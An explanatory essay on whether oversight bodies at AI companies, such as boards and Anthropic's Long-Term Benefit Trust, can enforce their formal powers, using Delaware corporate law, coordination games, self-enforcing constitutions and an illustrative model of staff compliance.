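# Shared beliefs and the enforceability of formal control over AI companies

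## What it takes for a right on paper to be obeyed

Several companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence have given an oversight body (a board, trust, foundation or committee) a legal right to check their managers. The body's strongest right is usually the power to dismiss the chief executive, or to choose the directors who can. The right is set out in a charter, contract or statute, but it changes what happens inside the company only if staff, investors, business partners and directors act as though the body's decision stands.

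People do not always obey a decision made under a formal right. A board can have an undisputed right to dismiss a chief executive and still see the dismissal reversed, even if no court strikes it down. For example, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days.

### What a board can order and what others can refuse

Delaware law is the usual reference point for large American companies. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders*, stockholders elect directors at an annual meeting. Each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. Under *§ 141. Board of directors*, the directors manage the company or direct the people who do. A majority of the board makes a quorum, and a majority of the directors present can act, so on a five-member board three directors can hold a meeting and two of them can carry a decision. The bylaws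 or the board set the terms on which officers, including the chief executive, hold their posts, so the board can normally dismiss an officer by vote. Holders of a majority of the shares can remove directors, usually without giving a reason.

A charter can reassign these rights by letting one class of shares elect particular directors. Only holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes how the three, as outside counsel, helped the AI developer Anthropic use such a class. Trustees hold shares of very little financial value that let them elect a growing number of directors, eventually three of five. The design includes an override, a legal power of shareholders, founders or staff to reverse or remove an oversight body. Here, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the arrangement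 without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, however, directors owe no duty to the people the public purpose would benefit. They satisfy their duty to the company and its stockholders if a decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over how directors balance these interests. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. In an unlisted company worth $50 billion, 2% is $1 billion. The form therefore lets directors put the public purpose ahead of profit, but very few people can sue them if they don't.

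None of these rules obliges anyone to cooperate. Engineers can quit, investors can decline to fund the next round, and a cloud company can withhold computing power as far as its contracts allow. Directors can vote against their colleagues, and Delaware law lets them resign at any time by giving notice. If enough of the staff leave, the board keeps legal control of a much diminished company.

### Formal and real authority

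The standard terms for this gap come from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). Formal authority is a right to decide, granted by law, charter or contract. Real authority is effective control over what people decide and do, whoever holds that right. The paper's examples include a board and its management.

They explain the gap by differences in information. In their model, a board and a manager face several projects that look alike until someone investigates. The board learns which project suits it best with probability *E*, and the manager learns which suits him best with probability *e*. Both probabilities depend on effort, which each side would rather avoid. If the board is informed, it picks its own favourite. If only the manager is informed, he proposes his favourite and the board approves it, because choosing blindly could turn out far worse. If neither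 is informed, no project goes ahead.

The manager therefore gets his way with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose the board, which holds all the formal authority, learns the facts one time in five and the manager four times in five. The board's choice then prevails in 20% of cases and the manager's in 64%, and no project goes ahead in the remaining 16%.

A board may have good reason to stay ignorant. Suppose it expects a profit of *B* from its own favourite project and α*B* from the manager's, where α measures how well their interests align. The marginal benefit of investigating harder is (1 − α*e*)*B*, where *e* is the manager's effort, so the board gains less from investigating the more it trusts the manager. Closer scrutiny also reduces the manager's effort, since he expects to be overruled more often. Urgent decisions and overloaded superiors shift more real authority to subordinates. Spreading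 the gains among several owners often does the same, because each leaves the checking to the others. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the finished annual report usually have to approve it. These conditions fit part-time directors of a fast-moving technical company fairly well.

Aghion and Tirole's model fits a crisis badly, because a board that dismisses a popular chief executive may be fully informed and still fail to enforce its decision. In the model, the board "may always overrule" the manager, and when it does, it gets the project it chose. A fully informed board (*E* = 1) therefore has real authority over everything. Aghion and Tirole need no exit option, because every decision in the basic model leaves both sides at least as well off as no project would. They note that quitting would enter naturally if the superior's choice could hurt the subordinate badly. When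 they add more subordinates, they make the tasks independent, so no subordinate has reason to care what the others do.

*Disobedience and Authority* (Marino, Matsusaka and Zabojnik, 2006) addresses part of this problem. In its model, a manager can neither do the work himself nor force the worker to do it, so he can only replace a worker who disobeys. Suppose the work is worth 10 if done right, a newcomer has an even chance of doing it right, and the disobedient worker would again produce nothing. Replacing him then gains 5 on average, before costs. The threat of dismissal is therefore credible if finding and training the newcomer costs 3, but not if it costs 7. The 2010 journal version accordingly broadens the idea of real authority to require both that the superior has the information to give an order and that the worker is willing to follow it.

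Marino and colleagues also found, in survey data on American organisations from 1996–97 and 2002, that workers had more autonomy where they were costly to replace and had good jobs open to them elsewhere. Skilled staff may get autonomy for other reasons too.

They also consider the case where each further replacement costs more than the last, and conclude that a manager with a large enough workforce can no longer enforce his orders. This matters more here than their main result, because it makes one worker's safety depend on how many others refuse. A company can replace one engineer who will not work for a new chief executive, but it cannot replace four hundred who refuse on the same day. Each of them can refuse safely if each expects the other 399 to do the same.

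### Guessing what the others will do

Game theorists call this a coordination game. Each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to choose, and there is more than one equilibrium, a set of choices where nobody can gain by changing only their own. The table shows the smallest version, with invented payoffs. A board has replaced the chief executive, and two engineers, A and B, each decide whether to stay or leave with the former chief executive. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

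| | B stays | B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **A leaves** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to stay, staying gives A 3 and leaving gives 1. If A expects B to leave, staying gives 0 and leaving gives 2. The same holds for B, so "both stay" and "both leave" are both equilibria. Each engineer would prefer that both stay, but they can still end up leaving. If A puts probability *p* on B's staying, then staying is worth 3*p* and leaving is worth 2 − *p*, so A does better by staying when *p* is above one half. The board's order therefore holds at *p* = 0.6 and fails at 0.4, even if pay, the law and the engineers' opinion of the board are the same in both cases. The board's legal right does not appear in the table, so in this example it matters only if it changes *p*.

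Engineers' private knowledge may not be enough to change it. Engineer A could learn that engineer B would like to stay and still doubt whether B knows the same about A. Common knowledge removes this doubt. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Public announcements come closer to producing common knowledge than private messages do.

*Laws and Authority* (Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite, 2016) gives an example about drivers. Reckless drivers always speed. Prudent drivers obey the speed limit only if they expect at least half of all drivers to obey it, since the police catch a speeder more easily when few others speed. There is a one-in-four chance that two-thirds of drivers are prudent. Otherwise only one-third are, and no driver can tell which share is the true one.

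A prudent driver takes his own prudence as mild evidence that the population is good and raises his estimate of that probability to 40%. Even if every prudent driver slowed down, he would expect only about 47% of the traffic to be slow. That is under half, so he speeds. Everyone else does too, even in a good population, where slow driving could have lasted. Suppose instead that a court knows whether the population is good and announces a speed limit only when it is. Prudent drivers dislike speeding no more than before, but the announcement leads them to expect enough others to slow down, so they slow down too.

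Where nobody makes an announcement, people rely on a focal point, the outcome they settle on because it stands out to all of them. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people how they would meet a stranger in New York without agreeing on a time or place beforehand. As the American Economic Association recounts, many of his students chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. In a 2005 interview with Steelman, published as *Thomas Schelling*, he explained that students at New England's single-sex colleges met their dates in New York, and their trains all arrived at Grand Central. Later students almost never gave that answer.

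The station stood out because of habits the respondents shared, and what stands out in a company crisis also depends on shared habits. The focal point could be a board's recorded vote or a founder whom the staff have followed for years, and corporate lawyers and research engineers could easily settle on different ones.

### The claim and its rivals

Mailath and colleagues define authority as the ability to influence what others do by what one says. In their simplest example, John proposes a restaurant and his friends all go there, because each wants to eat with the group and expects the others to follow John. They apply the same reasoning to law. A statute works because police, judges and jailers expect one another to act on it, not because it changes what anyone can physically do. For many years, Connecticut had a law against contraceptives that nearly everyone ignored. Shops sold them openly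 and no official intervened.

Widespread disobedience can end this kind of authority. In a repeated version of the driving example, once more than half the drivers have disobeyed a speed limit, even the prudent ones ignore the court from then on. The court therefore does better not to issue limits that most drivers would break, if it values the next round at least two-thirds as much as the current one.

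This leads to the claim at issue. A participant in an online exchange about Anthropic's trust argued, in roughly these terms, that an institution's power rests partly on perception, so talk of its weakness can weaken it. The talk that matters most is downplaying, in which a company or its leaders say publicly that its oversight body has little power or will not use it. Suppose a company assures investors that its trust would never really remove the chief executive, and engineer A reads this. A's own opinion of the trust may not change. But A knows that B has read it too, so *p* falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and A leaves when the trust does act.

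Many lawyers would say that power is what courts enforce. The Delaware Code's *§ 225. Contested election of directors* (2012) lets the Court of Chancery rule on whether an officer's removal was valid and who holds the office. Its *§ 227. Powers of Court in elections of directors* lets the court punish officers and directors who disobey its orders. A court with these powers can be an outside enforcer, meaning a court, regulator or attorney general able to impose the oversight body's decision without the staff's cooperation. A dismissed chief executive who kept signing contracts would probably lose in court, whatever the staff believed.

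Mailath and colleagues could reply that judges and bailiffs also act on expectations about one another. That is true but does not help the claim much, since a company's remarks about its own trust will hardly change anyone's expectation that people obey Delaware judges. The legal view has a different weakness, which is that a court can declare who the chief executive is but cannot make engineers willing to work for her. The contempt power in § 227 covers officers and directors, and the penalty for a disobedient corporation stops at $5,000.

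The other rival view is that power follows money and talent. If the company needs its investors' cash next month and its engineers have better offers elsewhere, the board was weak before anyone said so. If the payoff from leaving in the table rises to 4 in every case, both engineers leave, whatever they expect of each other. If it falls below zero, perhaps because leavers forfeit valuable shares, both stay. In either case only one equilibrium remains, so what people say about the board doesn't change the outcome. On this view, companies downplay their oversight bodies because those bodies are already weak.

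The claim therefore applies only where neither a court nor the balance of money and talent settles the matter alone. Some companies may be in that position and others far from it. It is hard to tell which, because people who call a right weak are often saying something true about it. If a lawyer points out that a supermajority of stockholders can override a trust, investors learn a fact they could have read in the charter. Evidence for the claim has to come from cases where expectations changed while legal rights, money and outside job offers stayed roughly the same.

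## The theory of self-enforcing constitutions

Political theorists have long studied rights that no outside party enforces, because no court stands above a sovereign state. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), found it surprising how easily the few govern the many. The governed always have more force on their side, he argued, so "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". He thought this was true of despots too, since a Roman emperor could force unarmed subjects to obey but had to persuade the guards he relied on to do it.

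Kingston University's *David Hume* summarises the several kinds of opinion Hume had in mind. People may believe that government benefits them in general, that certain rulers have a right to power, or that property rights deserve respect. Fear, affection and self-interest strengthen or limit these beliefs. An engineer at a company might think that the board's oversight is good for the business, or might simply accept that the directors are entitled to decide.

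Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, applied a similar idea to firms in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). He argued that an order has authority only if the recipient accepts it. People accept an order if they understand it, can carry it out, and think it fits both the organisation's purpose and their own interests. Most orders fall in what he called a zone of indifference, where employees comply without thinking about it. Barnard noticed that employees who benefit from the organisation press their colleagues to treat orders as binding. If a board dismisses a popular chief executive, an order to work for the replacement probably falls outside the zone.

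### One sovereign and two groups

People who all object to a ruler can still fail to resist him. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) explains this as a coordination problem among citizens. In the model, a sovereign faces two groups, A and B, and falls only if both resist. He will respect a limit on his power only if he would lose more than he gained by breaking it, which depends on whether both groups would resist. A limit that survives this way is a self-enforcing rule, which people keep without an outside force because each expects the others to keep and defend it.

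In an illustrative version of the game, groups A and B each start with 10. The sovereign gets 4 from holding office and can seize 3 from either group or from both. A group that resists loses 1. If both groups resist, the sovereign loses everything and the groups recover their property. If only one resists, he keeps what he took. The table gives the payoffs to the sovereign, A and B, in that order. If he seizes nothing, the payoffs are 4, 10 and 10.

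| | He seizes from both | He seizes from B only |
|---|---|---|
| **Both resist** | 0, 9, 9 | 0, 9, 9 |
| **Only A resists** | 10, 6, 7 | 7, 9, 7 |
| **Only B resists** | 10, 7, 6 | 7, 10, 6 |
| **Neither resists** | 10, 7, 7 | 7, 10, 7 |

When the sovereign seizes from both groups, each does better to resist if the other resists (a payoff of 9 rather than 7) and to give in if the other gives in (7 rather than 6). This is a coordination game with two equilibria. If the sovereign expects the groups to resist together, he leaves both alone.

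The sovereign does better by targeting B alone. Whatever B does, group A then gets 10 if it stands by and 9 if it resists. B can see that A will stand by, so it gives in, and the sovereign gets 7 instead of 4. Weingast stresses this asymmetry between victim and bystander, which citizens find hard to resolve without help.

Repetition gives A a reason to defend B, because A could be the next victim. Suppose each group values the next round at a fraction *d* of the current one. Suppose also that the groups defend each other until one of them stands by, and that after that neither ever resists and the sovereign takes from both in every round. If A stands by, it saves 1 now but loses 3 in each later round, and those later losses are worth 3*d*/(1 − *d*) today. A therefore does better to defend B if *d* is above one quarter.

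Even then, mutual defence is only one of the possible equilibria. If neither group expects help from the other, neither resists, however much both value the future. The sovereign can also share what he takes. If he takes 3 from B and gives 1 of it to A, A gains 2 by standing by, and will defend B only if *d* exceeds two-fifths. This threshold assumes that A expects the sovereign to turn on it later. If A trusts him to keep paying, it never resists, because it gets 11 in every round, which is more than an honest ruler would leave it.

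A written limit helps because the groups may disagree about what counts as a violation. B gains by resisting only if it thinks the chance of A joining in is above one third. Suppose the sovereign calls his seizure an emergency tax, and B thinks there is one chance in five that A will see it as a violation and join in. Resisting is then worth 6.6 to B, and giving in is worth 7. If both groups have already accepted a rule against taxes without parliament's consent, B might put the chance at four in five, which makes resisting worth 8.4. The rule helps only if A also has a reason to act on it, because it gives B no extra strength.

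Weingast applies the theory to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688–89. In the early 1680s the Crown had moved against one party, the Whigs, with the support of their rivals, the Tories. James II then alienated the Tories too and lost his throne, and Parliament set out limits on his successors. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, adds that constitutions often come out of crises. This fits the table, since a ruler who has wronged both groups gives both a reason to resist, which makes it easier for them to coordinate, their hardest problem.

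Writing the limit down may not be enough. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* (Leeson and Suarez, 2016) uses the charter of 1215 to evaluate this approach and describes the charter as eventually successful. The charter named a council of 25 barons to enforce it, but King John had the Pope annul it within about ten weeks, and civil war followed.

A constitution is also easier to enforce when obeying it means giving up less. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Weingast writes that "all successful constitutions lower the stakes of politics". He means that people will defend a constitution that protects what they most value. A ruler who stands to lose everything by obeying also has more reason to fight. If this carries over to companies, an oversight body should find it easier to enforce a delay or an audit than a dismissal.

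In *Why a Constitution?* (1989), the philosopher Russell Hardin drew a related distinction between contracts and constitutions. Each side of a contract would usually gain by taking the benefit without doing its own part, so the parties need an outside enforcer. A constitution has no such enforcer. Hardin argues that it works by coordination, because once people have organised their affairs around one arrangement, moving everyone to another is too difficult. They need not have agreed to the existing arrangement at the start or like it much.

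### Supporters who can compare notes

Weingast's groups have to know when the sovereign has wronged one of them. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) studies how they find out, focusing on a leader's "court" in the old sense of a place where the leader's main supporters gather and talk.

In his model, a leader needs captains to fight for him but can pay them only after he has won. By then he doesn't need them until the next challenger arrives, so he is tempted to cheat them. Under an absolute leader, the captains never talk to one another, so only the cheated captain withdraws his support. With a weak court, all the captains hear of the cheating and refuse to fight the next challenger. With a strong court, their loss of confidence brings on a challenge at once, and the leader falls.

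Myerson's numerical example shows how much this matters. If his unit of time is a year, holding power brings in 90 a year, a battle costs each captain 5, and a challenger arrives about once every five years. The leader and his rival have 30 captains each, so the odds are even. Each captain needs 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile, so the leader pays his captains 75 in total and keeps 15. At a discount rate of 5% a year, and allowing for the risk of defeat, keeping his promises is worth 100 to the leader.

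If he cheats everyone under a weak court, he keeps all 90 a year until the next challenger comes, an income worth 360. The captains can foresee this, so none will fight for him. Under a strong court, cheating is worth nothing, so his promises are credible. He gains by being easy to remove, because he could not recruit anyone otherwise.

The example is also a coordination game among the captains. If a leader facing a rival with 30 captains is expected to attract six or fewer, he cannot attract any, even by promising them his whole revenue, because his chance of winning is too small. Similarly, if staff expect hardly anyone to follow a replacement chief executive, generous pay may not persuade the first few.

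This argument gives only qualified support to oversight bodies, because Myerson's leader answers to his own supporters for promises he made them. A company's staff can form a strong court, since they talk every day and the chief executive can do little without them, but they may use that power to defend him against the board. Myerson notes that a court may not care if the leader cheats people its members regard as alien. The people a public benefit corporation is supposed to serve could easily fall into that group.

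Myerson argues that formal rules can gain protection if supporters treat a breach of the constitution as though the leader had cheated one of them. He thinks this is especially natural if the leader regularly proclaimed obedience to the constitution while winning their support. A founder who recruits engineers by telling them that the board can dismiss him gives them some reason to feel cheated if he later refuses to leave. They have much less reason if he has spent years downplaying the board.

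### What a law changes

Economists usually explain obedience to law by the penalties for breaking it. *The Republic of Beliefs* (Basu, 2018), a lecture on Basu's book of the same name, starts with the example of an entrepreneur who will open a coal mine if the revenue exceeds the cost. Suppose the revenue is 100 and the cost is 80. If the law bans the mine and sets a fine of 50, with a 50% chance of being caught, the expected fine of 25 exceeds the profit of 20, and the mine is no longer worth opening.

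Basu objects that this assumes the inspector will enforce the law. The inspector, the inspector's superiors and the judge also choose what to do. In Basu's figures, 54% of the grain in India's subsidised food system leaked out in 2004–05 and about 44% in 2007–08, although officials had a legal duty to deliver it. Once the game includes the enforcers as players, a new law gives nobody a new move and changes no payoffs. It can only shift people from one equilibrium to another that was already possible. VoxDev's *The republic of beliefs* (2019) claims that laws have no effect until they change what people believe about one another.

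Mailath and colleagues explain statutes in the same way. They imagine a law that sets income tax at 12.27%, with terrible penalties for not paying. If taxpayers, judges and jailers all behaved as though this law existed, nobody would gain by acting differently, even if no legislature had ever passed it. They say something like this happened in California, where people kept applying Mexican law long after the United States took the territory from Mexico. A law that was formally adopted can also go unenforced. During the Second World War, the United States government imprisoned Japanese Americans and took their property despite the constitution's guarantee of due process, and the Supreme Court allowed it.

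The argument assumes, as Mailath and colleagues openly state, that people care only about physical outcomes. They accept that a law may also make people feel guilty about breaking it. In the earlier example of two engineers, if guilt took more than 2 off the payoff from leaving, both would stay whatever each expected the other to do. Hume's belief in a right to power can work this way, since a person can hold it without thinking about anyone else. Some obedience to boards is probably of this kind, and talk about how others will behave would do little to weaken it.

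Where expectations do matter, the law still has to change them. The legal scholar Richard McAdams argues that it can do so by acting as a focal point. In an example from Myerson, two peasants arrive at the same ripe field. If one claims the harvest and the other defers, the claimant gets, say, 4 and the other gets nothing. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 2. If nothing distinguishes them, each claims two times in three, so they fight in four cases out of nine and neither gains anything on average. If a leader whom both recognise names one of them, that peasant claims and the other defers because a fight would be worse. The leader needs no police, even though both peasants want the harvest.

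*Compliance on the Cheap*, a review of McAdams's book in The New Rambler, notes that he treats when this works as a complex question. The situation must have several equilibria, and one message must stand out. In a fight over who runs a company, the board and the chief executive may both issue statements, and staff can follow either.

### Who decides what counts as a breach

The problem of competing messages is central to the work of Weingast and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) complain that many social scientists equate law with a government strong enough to enforce its rules. They point to two decades of largely failed attempts to build the rule of law in poor countries as a sign that this view leaves something out.

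*What Is Law?*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, summarises an article in which Hadfield and Weingast argue that legal order does not require a central enforcer. Ordinary people can punish a wrongdoer, for instance by all refusing to deal with him, but they need a shared institution that classifies conduct as wrongful or acceptable. Suppose ten people, each judging alone, would recognise a certain breach four times out of five. If their judgements are independent, all ten will recognise it only about 11% of the time. If they all follow one public ruling, either all of them will punish the wrongdoer or none will.

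This helps to explain why general rules, open procedures, stability and impersonal judgement are important in legal systems. People are more willing to make sacrifices to punish a wrong done to someone else if they expect the same rules to protect them later. They also need to be able to predict how the institution will classify a case.

An oversight body is often a party to the dispute it has to judge. When a board dismisses a chief executive, it also judges whether the dismissal was justified. Staff who doubt the directors' motives may not accept that judgment, particularly if the directors give vague reasons. A court or a respected outside investigator could judge the dispute better, if either could report in time.

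### From states to companies

Weingast's game can be applied to a company with the chief executive as the sovereign and staff and investors as the two groups. The oversight body's rights are the written limit, and the violation is a refusal to accept a dismissal. Staff may instead see the board as the sovereign and a dismissal without explanation as the violation. Although the charter determines which reading is legally right, several hundred engineers may still believe the other.

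Employees can usually leave a company more easily than citizens can leave a state. In the numerical example, suppose B can respond to a seizure by leaving and keep 8. It will stay and resist only if it thinks A is more than two-thirds likely to help, which is twice the earlier threshold. Easy exit therefore makes people less willing to stay and defend a rule. But a mass departure can ruin a company, so employees who threaten to leave together can exert far more pressure than most citizens can. The theory does not predict whether staff will use that threat to support the board or to oppose it.

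Leeson (2011), in *Government, clubs, and constitutions*, is more hopeful about private organisations. He argues that clubs have reasons to keep their own rules that governments lack. Their owners profit from keeping the rules, they face strong competition, and members can choose the club whose rules suit them. The argument fits an AI company less well than a golf club if the rule may require the company to give up profit, because the owners then gain from compliance only if customers, staff or regulators reward it. Engineers can also choose which company to join, which could help an oversight body if they join because of that body, or hurt it if they join because of the founder.

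The most obvious difference between a state and a company is that courts can enforce a company's charter from outside, while Hardin's constitution has no outside enforcer. Myerson allows that a leader below the top of a hierarchy may have a superior who can settle disputes between the leader and supporters. A court ruling can also let everyone learn at the same time whose claim is valid, so it can coordinate staff whom the judge has no power to command. Timing limits both effects, because even a quick ruling may take weeks and staff may make up their minds in a few days.

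Companies also seldom go through the same crisis twice with the same people. If A puts the chance of a repeat at one in ten, then *d* is at most 0.1. Standing by saves A 1 point now and loses it at most a third of a point later, so A stands by. People who expect to meet again at other companies have more to lose, as do directors who care about their reputations, but the repeated game gives much weaker protection here than in politics.

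Finally, a chief executive can often buy support. Bandeira (2024) models constitutions whose enforcers a leader can bribe or threaten, and asks what would still lead them to oppose him. In a company, such bribes can be legal. A chief executive and friendly investors may be able to offer shares, promotions or jobs at a new firm, while trustees whose shares have almost no financial value can offer little. If the offers are large enough, expectations stop mattering and the account based on money and talent is correct.

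### Can beliefs explain anything at all?

A critic could object that this theory fits any outcome. Whether the staff obey the board or revolt, the explanation is that they expected one another to do so. Nobody recorded these expectations beforehand, so the explanation can never be proved wrong.

The theorists' own results give the critic some support. Mailath and colleagues call authority "indeterminate" when any group could hold it in some equilibrium, and they show that it is indeterminate in simple coordination games like the choice of a restaurant. Myerson's model predicts how many supporters a leader will have but not who will become leader. His treatment of tyrants is also a little too convenient. The model implies that a leader cannot recruit supporters who expect him to abuse them, yet Ivan the Terrible and Stalin did abuse theirs. Myerson calls such cases exceptional and says that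 the early supporters must have misjudged the man. That may be true, but one can excuse almost any failure of a theory about expectations by saying that people's expectations were wrong.

The objection is right about explanations that infer beliefs from the outcome, but it is weaker against predictions about what changes behaviour. If expectations matter, telling all the staff something at a public meeting should affect them more than telling each of them privately. A theory based only on pay and outside offers gives no reason for a difference. A clear violation of a written rule should also provoke more joint resistance than an ambiguous one that does the same damage. Neither the public setting nor the clarity of the violation should matter where pay or the courts already leave only one sensible choice.

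Mailath and colleagues also find that people are more likely to have authority if they are well informed or stubborn. A friend who will go to only one restaurant, for example, can end up choosing for everyone. In one of their models, three people follow the majority until a lone dissenter proves right. They then follow the dissenter until the other two disagree with him and prove right. If one person is right 90% of the time and the others 60%, the group follows the well-informed person about 77% of the time and the majority about 19%. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, then, a poorly informed board would struggle to win authority.

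Researchers could test the theory more directly by asking staff, before a crisis, how many colleagues would accept a decision by the board. If the answers did not help predict what staff later did, after accounting for pay and outside offers, that would cast serious doubt on the theory.

Such a clean test is rarely possible in real companies, because a remark that a trust is weak may also be news to some listeners. The best evidence would come from a remark that repeated what every listener already knew privately. If behaviour still changed, the most likely reason would be that the remark had made the fact common knowledge.

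## A model of an oversight body's order, with numbers

Saying that an oversight body is weak can weaken it only if whether its orders are followed depends on what the staff expect. A simple illustrative model shows when that is the case. It uses standard game theory, but its numbers are invented, so it can show how the factors interact but not how large any of them is in a real company.

Suppose an oversight body dismisses a chief executive and orders the staff to work for a replacement. Each employee either complies with the order or defies it, perhaps by threatening to follow the old chief executive elsewhere. The order then either stands or collapses. An employee who complied gains *b* if it stands and loses *c* if it collapses, since the returning executive may remember who helped the replacement. An employee who defied it loses *d* if it stands and gains *a* if it collapses.

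If an employee puts the chance that the order stands at *P*, complying is worth *Pb* − (1 − *P*)*c* and defying is worth (1 − *P*)*a* − *Pd*. Complying is at least as good when *P* reaches

*p\** = (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*).

With *a* = 3, *b* = 4, *c* = 2 and *d* = 1, *p\** is 5/10, so employees comply if they think the order has at least a 50% chance of standing.

Three things determine *P*. An outside enforcer imposes the order with probability *q*, even if the staff defy it. Someone uses an override with probability *v*, even if the staff comply. In all other cases the outcome depends on the staff, and the order stands with a probability equal to *r*, the share of colleagues the employee expects to comply. Therefore

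*P* = *q* + (1 − *v* − *q*)*r*.

The game between two engineers in the opening section is the special case with no enforcer and no override.

### Where talk can matter

*P* cannot fall below *q*, however little compliance people expect, so if *q* is above *p\**, everyone complies whatever anyone says about the oversight body. *P* also cannot rise above 1 − *v*, so if 1 − *v* is below *p\**, everyone defies the order even if they expect all their colleagues to obey. Expectations decide the outcome only when *p\** is between *q* and 1 − *v*. In that case, each person does better to defy the oversight body if the level of compliance they expect is below a tipping point of (*p\** − *q*) / (1 − *v* − *q*).

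If *q* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.1, the tipping point is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Suppose a public statement that the oversight body is weak lowers *r* from 0.6 to 0.35. The table shows how *P* changes in this company and in two others, one with a stronger enforcer and one where an override is more likely.

| | *P* before the statement (*r* = 0.6) | *P* after it (*r* = 0.35) | Lowest and highest possible *P* | Result |
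|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.2, *v* = 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.445 | 0.2 to 0.9 | Staff switch from complying to defying |
| *q* = 0.6, *v* = 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.705 | 0.6 to 0.9 | Staff comply either way |
| *q* = 0.2, *v* = 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Staff defy either way |

The damage is greater than the drop in the first row. Once everyone sees that everyone else will defy the order, *r* falls to zero and the order stands only if the enforcer steps in, which happens one time in five. If *r* had stayed above the tipping point, everyone would have complied and the order would have stood nine times in ten.

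A statement can also change what people believe about *q* or *v*. Suppose employees learn from it that shareholders can override the oversight body more easily than they had thought, and raise their estimate of *v* from 0.1 to 0.3. The tipping point rises to 0.6 even if nobody has changed their mind about their colleagues.

Job offers also affect whether staff comply, and their terms can matter more than their size. In the first company, an employee who defies an order that stands loses 1. If a rival firm guarantees every employee a job worth 3 whether or not the order stands, that loss becomes a gain of 3. Then *p\** rises to 5/6 and the tipping point to about 0.90, so staff comply only if they expect nearly everyone else to. If the guaranteed job is worth 3.5, *p\** passes 0.9 and the order fails regardless of what anyone says.

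### When others move first

The outcome seldom depends on staff alone. Suppose that, where neither an enforcer nor an override settles the dispute, the order depends on a weighted average of support from staff (0.5), a partner that supplies computing power (0.3), and investors (0.2). If people expect support of 0.6 from each group, overall support is 0.6 and the order holds, as before.

If the computing partner moves first and publicly sides with the dismissed executive, expected support falls to 0.42, just under the tipping point, even if expectations about the other two groups stay the same. Investors see this and withdraw, which lowers expected support to 0.3, and the staff then defy the order as well. If the partner had publicly backed the oversight body, expected support would have risen to 0.72. If the partner had abandoned the oversight body in secret, the others would still have complied,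 and the order would have had a 69% chance of standing. The partner's influence comes largely from acting early and publicly.

Currency speculators face a similar problem. In *Does One Soros Make a Difference?*, Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004) modelled a central bank that defends a fixed exchange rate against many small traders and one large one. The bank's strength, θ, is the share of traders who must sell to break the rate. Suppose a trader pays 0.4 to attack and receives 1 if the attack works. Small traders alone break the rate when θ is below 0.6. A single trader who held all the selling power and knew θ almost exactly would break it at nearly any θ below 1, because he would have nobody to coordinate with.

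A large trader's presence makes small traders more willing to attack. The effect can be small if the large trader knows no more than they do, but it is much larger if they see his position before choosing their own. Evidence from real markets is less clear. Corsetti and colleagues cite a 1998 International Monetary Fund study which concluded that hedge funds moved later than most other investors in the Asian crisis.

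Directors often move last and can reverse their own decision, which works like an override in the model. If staff think the directors will probably give way under pressure, and so raise *v* from 0.1 to 0.4, the tipping point rises to 0.75. Directors who look hesitant can therefore lose the staff's support before any director changes a vote.

### Does the theory leave expectations any room?

So far *r* has been a free parameter. One possible source for its value is the theory of global games, in which players are slightly unsure of the payoffs and each has a slightly different estimate of them. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, showed that in games with two players and two actions, this small uncertainty can remove all but one of the equilibria.

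Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain the result with an example of two investors. Investing pays θ if both invest and θ − 1 if only one does, and staying out pays nothing. If both know θ exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, both investing and both staying out are equilibria. Suppose instead that each sees θ with a small private error. An investor who estimates θ at just below 0 stays out. An investor whose estimate is slightly above 0 also stays out, because the other may well have a lower estimate and stay out. Repeating this reasoning rules out investing at higher and higher estimates. The same reasoning, starting from estimates above 1, where an investor would invest even alone, rules out not investing at lower and lower estimates.

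The two chains meet at one half. A person whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff thinks the other person's estimate is equally likely to be above or below it, so investing is worth θ − ½, which is zero at θ = ½. This result holds however small the errors in the estimates are. With many players, the person at the cutoff treats every possible share of players investing as equally likely.

Suppose the unknown in the model is the oversight body's legal position, which could range from almost certain enforcement to almost certain override. An employee at the cutoff then expects half of the others to comply. Putting *r* = ½ into the formula gives *P* = (1 + *q* − *v*)/2, which is above *p\** = 0.5 exactly when *q* is greater than *v*. The order therefore holds if enforcement is more likely than an override, as it is with *q* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.1, and fails if enforcement is less likely.

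This result counts against the view that talk can weaken an oversight body. If staff rely only on private estimates, their expectations of one another follow from the law and the payoffs, so a remark that changes neither should have no effect. But the result is less secure when a dispute involves several kinds of player. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extended it to any number of players and actions, and found that which outcome survives may depend on fine details of the errors in the players' estimates. In a company, it could depend on whether the computing partner knows more than the staff.

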